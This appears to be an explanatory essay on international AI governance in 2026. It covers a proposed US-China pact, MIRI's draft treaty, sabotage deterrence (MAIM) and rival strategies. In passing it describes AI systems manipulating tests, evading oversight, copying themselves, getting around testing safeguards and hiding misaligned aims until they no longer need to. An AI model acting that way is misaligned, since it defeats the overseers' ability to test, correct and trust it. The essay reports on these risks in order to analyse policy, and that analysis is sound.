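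The paper's evidence mostly concerns Anthropic's finances. Amodei published his September essay the day after news emerged that the company hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares. Anthropic had also committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud service over ten years, and $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, both computing companies.

These commitments show that Anthropic expected to keep growing, and they give it a strong motive to prefer rules it can afford. But they don't prove its warning insincere, because a company that fears AI but expects its rivals to continue would also keep buying computing power. The charge also doesn't explain why academics such as Bengio, or an institute like MIRI, want much stricter limits than Anthropic does. Anthropic also later delayed a training run, although only by weeks.

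The charge is more convincing about China than about competition between American companies, because Amodei's essay asked for continued export controls, stronger measures against distillation and a lasting lead for democratic countries. Chinese companies also have interests at stake. Strict rules on releasing open-weight models would threaten their position on Hugging Face, where the Global Times says their models account for 41% of downloads, more than American ones.

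China is also building partnerships outside the talks with Washington. In July it announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These countries could be valuable allies if negotiations moved to the UN General Assembly, where every member has one vote.

### Could a pact work without trust?

The United States and China agreed on a hotline at the summit despite not trusting each other, which offers some support for Wagman's claim that they can make a pact without trust. Wagman would begin with the disasters that both want to avoid, such as AI that copies itself, evades oversight or helps someone make a biological weapon. The two countries would agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of development to slow or stop if those signs appeared. They would not have to agree on privacy, censorship, military AI or a permanent limit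 on the speed of development. Since nobody can detect all cheating, the aim would be to make it risky and expensive enough that keeping the pact was the better choice.

Such a pact would be easier to sign than the MIRI draft, because neither country would have to stop anything until a warning sign appeared. Choosing the signs would be harder. Wagman suggests five:

- AI rapidly taking over more AI research
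- increasingly sophisticated attempts by AI to manipulate tests
- sharp advances in dangerous biological or hacking abilities
- unusual increases in computing power
- ways of developing AI that leave people less able to see what it is doing

At least the first two have arguably already appeared at American companies, in Claude's growing share of Anthropic's programming and in the Hugging Face incident. If the pact set its limits at these levels, American companies would have to slow down on the first day. If it set them higher, each government would have a reason to argue for limits that its own companies had not yet reached.

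Most of the signs are also invisible from outside. A satellite can detect a new data centre, but it can't measure how much of a company's research is done by AI. The two governments would need inspectors or evaluators whom both accepted, and they have announced no plans for any. A pact may therefore be possible even if the governments don't trust each other, but it would need a verification system that hasn't been built yet.

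Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The task force is a useful comparison because it has influence without a treaty. Countries review each other's controls, and the task force publishes a list of those with serious weaknesses. Banks then treat the listed countries with more caution, which puts pressure on countries that need foreign banks. The threat of losing access to AI chips might put similar pressure on small countries. It would be much less effective against the United States or China, because few countries could do without either.

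A bigger problem is that Wagman's design is meant for leaders who would slow down if they were sure their rival would too. Trump refuses because, he says, regulation would hold back innovation, and better ways to catch Chinese cheating would not answer that objection. Wagman's argument is a good reply to the claim that a deal is impossible because China would cheat, but a pact would still need an American president who wanted one.

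### Other countries and the United Nations

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a declaration on controlling frontier AI on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the signatories want mandatory testing of frontier models and are open to an international oversight body.

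Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries, including Denmark, Estonia and the Netherlands, supported the declaration at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Four days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) put the number of countries at 26. Neither the United States nor China had joined. The signatories could still make testing compulsory for any company that sells AI in their countries, but the declaration doesn't oblige them to.

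On the day of the launch, the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". The panel can't order governments to do anything, but it could eventually help to judge whether there is a scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe. The *Statement on Superintelligence* doesn't specify who should make that judgement. The day after the launch, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address.

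Sam Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Company leaders rarely make such requests to the Council, but a briefing has no legal effect. The Council can pass binding resolutions, though the United States and China can each veto them.

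Aguirre welcomed the week's speeches but wanted governments to act at home immediately. He called for them to require licences for developing or releasing AI systems, hold executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and halt recursive self-improvement. He also wanted countries to exclude from their markets any company that failed to meet basic safety requirements. A country without a frontier AI company could do this alone, but it would lose access to the excluded products, and the company might not lose much if the market were small.

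In Paris on 9 November, governments, researchers and leading AI companies promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to Teige's *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (2026). The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) describes protection against AI's risks as a shared responsibility that no state, company or international organisation can meet alone. It also commits the signatories to encouraging the wider use of AI. It is more concrete than the September declaration because companies took part and it covers incident warnings, but it relies on the companies to keep their word.

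Britain wants to go further in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improved itself without human direction.

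The G20 is a promising place to try because the United States and China are both members. But it usually works by consensus, so Trump could block the compact or insist on weaker wording. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). A parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September. Waiting may help Britain match its rules to other countries', but a failure to agree abroad could then delay binding rules at home.

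### What the draft treaty would still need

Governments have taken small steps towards a few parts of the MIRI draft:

| What the draft needs | Nearest step so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on very large training runs | Sanders's bill | Support from a government |
| Approval and monitoring of smaller runs | The Finnish–Norwegian call for mandatory tests | A legal duty, and checks before training starts |
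| Declared and inspected AI chips | US export controls | A shared register and foreign inspectors |
| Limits on AI research | None | Everything |
| A council run by the United States and China | Their AI dialogue | Power to make decisions |
| Quick answers about suspected cheating | The incident hotline | Deadlines, and a duty to answer |
| Sanctions or force against violators | None | Everything |

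No government appears to have endorsed the draft's limits on training and research, its international inspections of data centres, or its rules on attacking a secret project. Several governments do support testing, incident reports and independent checks. These would make AI companies easier to supervise, but a country could adopt all of them without slowing AI development.

MIRI's suggested path to a treaty also begins modestly, with secure channels between officials and notice of major training runs. The hotline is a first step towards such channels. Notice of training runs would be a natural next request, because each country would learn something about what the other was building without having to stop anything itself.

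Even the binding laws that governments have applied to chips serve a different purpose from the draft treaty. Export controls keep chips away from a rival, while the treaty would let members trade chips as long as inspectors could track them. The same customs records and checks on buyers could help with both. But each new export restriction gives China another reason to build its own chip industry, which inspectors would also have to monitor.

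The countries behind the Finnish–Norwegian declaration have more leverage than its wording suggests. One of them, the Netherlands, is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. The Dutch government could, in principle, require buyers of new machines to track the chips they make with them. This would probably need American support, since ASML depends on American parts and the United States has long influenced where it may sell. The requirement would cover only future chips, but it would be a step towards a treaty that governments could take without first getting China's agreement.

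## What do those who reject a treaty or a pause propose instead?

Some people who reject a treaty or a pause fear superintelligence as much as MIRI does but expect any treaty to fail. Others think a slowdown would do more damage than AI will. The four main alternatives are threatening to sabotage a rival's project, keeping democracies ahead in AI, developing AI quickly with few rules, and strengthening society's defences.

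### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states restrain each other with threats. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works in four steps:

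1. A government learns that a rival is close to building superintelligence.
2. It expects to lose either way, because the rival will dominate it if the AI stays under control and may endanger everyone if it doesn't.
3. It threatens to sabotage the project. If the rival continues, it starts with covert interference, moves on to open cyberattacks, and bombs the data centres only as a last resort.
4. The rival expects this, so it doesn't try.

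MAIM is attractive because it could work without a signed treaty or trust. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Since governments will want to sabotage each other's projects anyway, they argue, those governments should make the standoff as stable as possible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that such a standoff may arise by default. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual threats slow both countries down, whereas a race speeds them up.

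A threat deters a government only if its project is likely enough to fail. Suppose that success would gain it G, and that losing the project to sabotage would cost it L, both compared with not trying. It does better to hold back if:

chance that sabotage stops the project > G ÷ (G + L)

If G is 10 and L is 5, sabotage has to succeed more than two-thirds of the time to deter the government. The rival must notice the project in time, be willing to attack, and attack effectively. If each of these has an 85% chance, given the ones before it, sabotage has only a 61% chance of success, and the government should go ahead. At 90% each, the chance is 73%, and it should hold back. These numbers are invented, but they show that a small weakness at every step can make the deterrent fail.

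Detecting a rival's superintelligence project may be the hardest step in deterring it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* explains that deterrence needs a level of AI progress that rivals can detect early enough for an attack to prevent superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's creators acknowledge. Unlike a missile launch, AI progress is gradual and mostly invisible from outside.

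The threat also has to be believable. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, which makes the threat less believable, just as it weakens a treaty's enforcement. Secret sabotage is less risky, so a government is more likely to go through with it. But if engineers don't realise that someone sabotaged their training run, they may fix the fault and carry on.

Keeping the conflict limited gets harder as AI projects become more secure. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if they became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. This is especially a problem for *Superintelligence Strategy* because it also recommends information security, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, and defences against theft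 would also protect against sabotage.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* replies that governments can improve their ability to monitor and sabotage each other's AI projects. They could, for example, tell each other where their chips are and agree in advance on what would provoke an attack. These steps would help, but they are much of what a treaty would provide. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is sceptical of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a whole. MAIM is probably more useful as a description of how governments might behave without a treaty than as a replacement for one.

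Deterrence keeps two of the four measures, security and a slowdown on both sides. It sets no condition for ending the slowdown and gives the public no say.

### Keeping a democratic lead

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. In his view, the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models and whether they hold back a dangerous one, rather than being a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He also thinks carefully built AI would be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. He therefore wants export controls and strong security to protect democratic countries' lead, and wants those countries to use part of it to slow down.

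Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, would prefer a global pause but wants a backup plan. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) criticises the view that a worried company must "Stop Unilaterally" and "Raise Awareness", which is roughly what Häggström asks of Anthropic. He objects that this leaves no plan for a race that continues anyway. If there is no global pause, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts, perhaps two months or six. They would do this at the last possible moment, so that they could study AI just short of superintelligence.

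The AI Futures Project compares five strategies for the United States. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, summarises them along these lines:

| Plan | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| A | Make a deal with China to slow down together |
| B | Sabotage rival projects to gain time |
| C | Build up a lead, then use it up on safety |
| D | Race to superintelligence |
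| S | Shut frontier development down |

If a pause and talks with China failed, Lifland would fall back on Plan B. American companies would resume development slowly while the United States tried to hold China back.

This is close to MAIM, except that only one side is supposed to carry out sabotage. China would be unlikely to accept that, for the reason Hendrycks and Khoja give. It could attack American data centres in return, and the United States would then lose time as well.

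The best argument against relying on a lead is that the lead is too short. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that alignment would probably take more than an extra year, and he wasn't sure that a decade would be enough. Companies may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and redo a training run. Some failures may stay hidden, because a capable model with the wrong aims could behave well until it no longer needed to. If alignment took two extra years, an American lead of eight months would cover a third of that time. Plan B would have to get the other 16 months by holding China back.

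In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the reasoning behind Alexander's backup plan. He compares it with an American entrepreneur's openly domineering plan. The two differ greatly in tone, but he thinks they rest on the same argument: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should build it first. A Chinese company could reason the same way.

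Amodei denies that his strategy amounts to a rush to finish safe AI before someone else finishes a dangerous one. That is a fair answer about his intentions but a less convincing one about the strategy's effects, because his first reason for not pausing is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Amodei's version keeps strong security, some domestic pacing and limited cooperation with China. Plan B keeps more, because Lifland would try a pause and a treaty first.

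Some analysts would rather not commit to any of these plans yet. In *Import AI 473* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a RAND paper that recommends "Freedom of Action", in which the United States spends money now to preserve its options. The government would learn where AI computing power is, develop the technology to verify agreements, train regulators and prepare emergency plans, so that a future president could choose a treaty or a race. These preparations are sensible, but Barnett's work on the closing window for a pause suggests that some options may disappear while the government is still deciding.

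### Developing AI quickly

The case for rapid development starts with the harm a delay would cause. Although Alexander helped write Plan A, he concedes much of this case in Astral Codex Ten. He says that trying to prevent technological progress has historically been one of the worst possible bets, and that even limited attempts lead to preventable poverty and death.

Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so delaying a cure by two years would lead to about 20 million deaths, or 0.25% of the world's eight billion people. If only people alive today count, the delay is justified only if it reduces the chance of human extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. People who think AI poses almost no such risk can reasonably say that a delay wouldn't reduce it that much.

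The other main argument is that China could gain a military and economic advantage if the United States slows down and China doesn't. A slowdown could also hurt the American economy. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could account for up to 2.5% of US output next year, and notes that AI shares fell in the week the companies' leaders called for restraint.

Supporters of rapid development also distrust the controls that a slowdown would need. The objections to Plan A that Mowshowitz collected include claims that the market can handle alignment and that government control of computing power leads to authoritarianism. The first claim is somewhat persuasive, since customers don't want AI that disobeys them. But customers can only reject faults they can see, so a dangerous model could still sell well if Kokotajlo is right about hidden failures.

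Alexander replies that a careful path would still bring benefits extremely fast. Plan A describes economies roughly doubling every year, and he suggests that it could produce a cancer cure by 2035, well before many enthusiasts for rapid development expect one. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers". Rao (2026) uses the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" for a similar idea in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*.

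This reply depends on the same forecast as the warning. If AI will soon be able to cure cancer within a decade, the world can accept a delay of a few years. If AI will bring only modest improvements, a slowdown would give up some of them for very little benefit. Alexander admits that in that case he is "wrong about everything", and Mowshowitz agrees that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A.

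Of the alternatives, rapid development keeps the least of the four measures. Supporters who mainly want to beat China have a reason to protect model weights, but those who mainly want AI to spread quickly have a reason to publish them. The public would influence AI as customers and as voters in ordinary elections.

### Making society more resilient

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people on both sides exaggerate how suddenly AI will change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal", and reject the view of it as something like a separate species.

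They divide technological change into three stages, which the legal review site Jotwell illustrates with law firms. Creating a better language model is invention, and building a legal research tool with it is innovation. Diffusion is getting law firms everywhere to use the tool, which is usually the slow part because people have to learn new skills and change how they work. O'Reilly, reporting a conversation with Narayanan, gives a 2025 example of slow diffusion. OpenAI had released models that reason before answering, but on a given day only 7% of ChatGPT's paying users and fewer than 1% of its free users used them.

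Slow diffusion gives people time to notice problems and fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prioritize resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, over limits on development. A hospital with good backups can survive a cyberattack whether the attacker used a licensed American model, a stolen one or an open-weight one. This gives resilience an advantage over a treaty or a pause, which can fail if a single country cheats.

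Narayanan applied the argument to AI research in September 2026. Anthropic had just estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Narayanan replied that this didn't imply that superintelligence was close. He pointed out that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects the same in research, where AI will take over any task that people can specify, and people will do the hard-to-define work in between.

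He also warned that AI could increase each researcher's output without speeding up science as a whole, partly because researchers who use the same models may end up with similar ideas.

Events since the original essay support parts of this view. Thompson noted in 2026 that employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed easy to automate. In mathematics, though, AI has clearly produced progress as well as output. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 settled one of the field's most famous problems. This weakens the general warning but doesn't refute Narayanan, because computers can check proofs much more easily than most scientific ideas.

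The Hugging Face incident is harder to reconcile with the argument from slow diffusion. It happened during OpenAI's own tests, so nobody had to adopt a new product first. An AI company invents the model, builds tools with it and is its first user, so all three stages can happen at one company within weeks. Slow diffusion limits how quickly AI can transform hospitals or law firms, but it gives much less protection against an accident at the developer. Resilience also helps little if a disaster kills everyone.

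Narayanan accepts part of this. He thinks people can stay in control as long as they check the research process at enough points. Full recursive self-improvement could remove those checks, and he considers it a more important and practical target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence. His view is close to Amodei's proposed speed limit, though he is one of the best-known sceptics.

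He would therefore keep a narrow limit on development, along with strong security and outside oversight. His view gives no reason for a general pause or a treaty like MIRI's.

### The beliefs that divide the camps

It is hard to compare these strategies in practice. The AI Futures Project complained in July 2026 that nobody had publicly worked through the rivals to Plan A as detailed scenarios, so their hidden difficulties might not have come out. The Project has an interest in saying so, but the complaint seems fair. Most of the disagreement comes from four beliefs, and evidence could change each of them:

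| Belief | Evidence that would strengthen the case for slowing down | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is very hard | Outsiders find hidden aims in models that had passed every safety test | Auditors reliably find flaws that others secretly planted, over several generations of models |
| Superintelligence could come soon | AI progress speeds up sharply without a similar increase in chips or staff | AI does nearly all of a company's research for a year, and progress barely speeds up |
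| China would agree to a deal | China accepts inspectors or gives notice of training runs | China refuses a verifiable offer that treats both countries equally |
| AI companies could gain too much power | Companies keep their best models to themselves for longer and resist outside checks | Governments use chip registers and inspections against their critics |

On alignment, Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI would more likely than not turn against people, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. MIRI's Nate Soares, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers. More good behaviour from today's models won't persuade someone who expects failures to stay hidden. Planted flaws are a better test because the people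 who plant them already know the right answer.

The dispute about how soon superintelligence could come involves several separate disputes. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will quickly transform the world. Narayanan could accept the first and still reject the other two. Many forecast timelines became shorter in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. These opinions are informed, but they aren't measurements and shouldn't settle the matter.

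Some of the disagreement may be about how powerful superintelligence would be, more than when it will arrive. The journalist Timothy Lee, also quoted by Mowshowitz, sees a wide gap between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who don't. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, similarly find it hard to see a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the debate should centre on runaway self-improvement. The Hugging Face incident gives that doubt some support, because it happened without runaway self-improvement.

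Whether China would agree is the easiest of these beliefs for governments to test, because they could make an offer. Despite its title, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advised readers not to rule out the two leaders doing so. Plan A's creators put the chance of their plan, or something like it, happening at only 5 to 20%. As a precedent for cooperation, Kokotajlo cites the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly against Germany even though Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the atomic bomb project.

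Nearly everyone in this debate fears concentrated power, but they disagree about who would hold it. Amodei worries most about authoritarian states, and many supporters of rapid development worry about their own government. The AI Futures Project worries about the winners of the race, whoever they are. It expects that even if alignment succeeded, a tiny group, or a single person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Kokotajlo adds that a president could use superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, to become a dictator at home. People who agree with him have a reason to oppose a race even if they are sure their own country would win.
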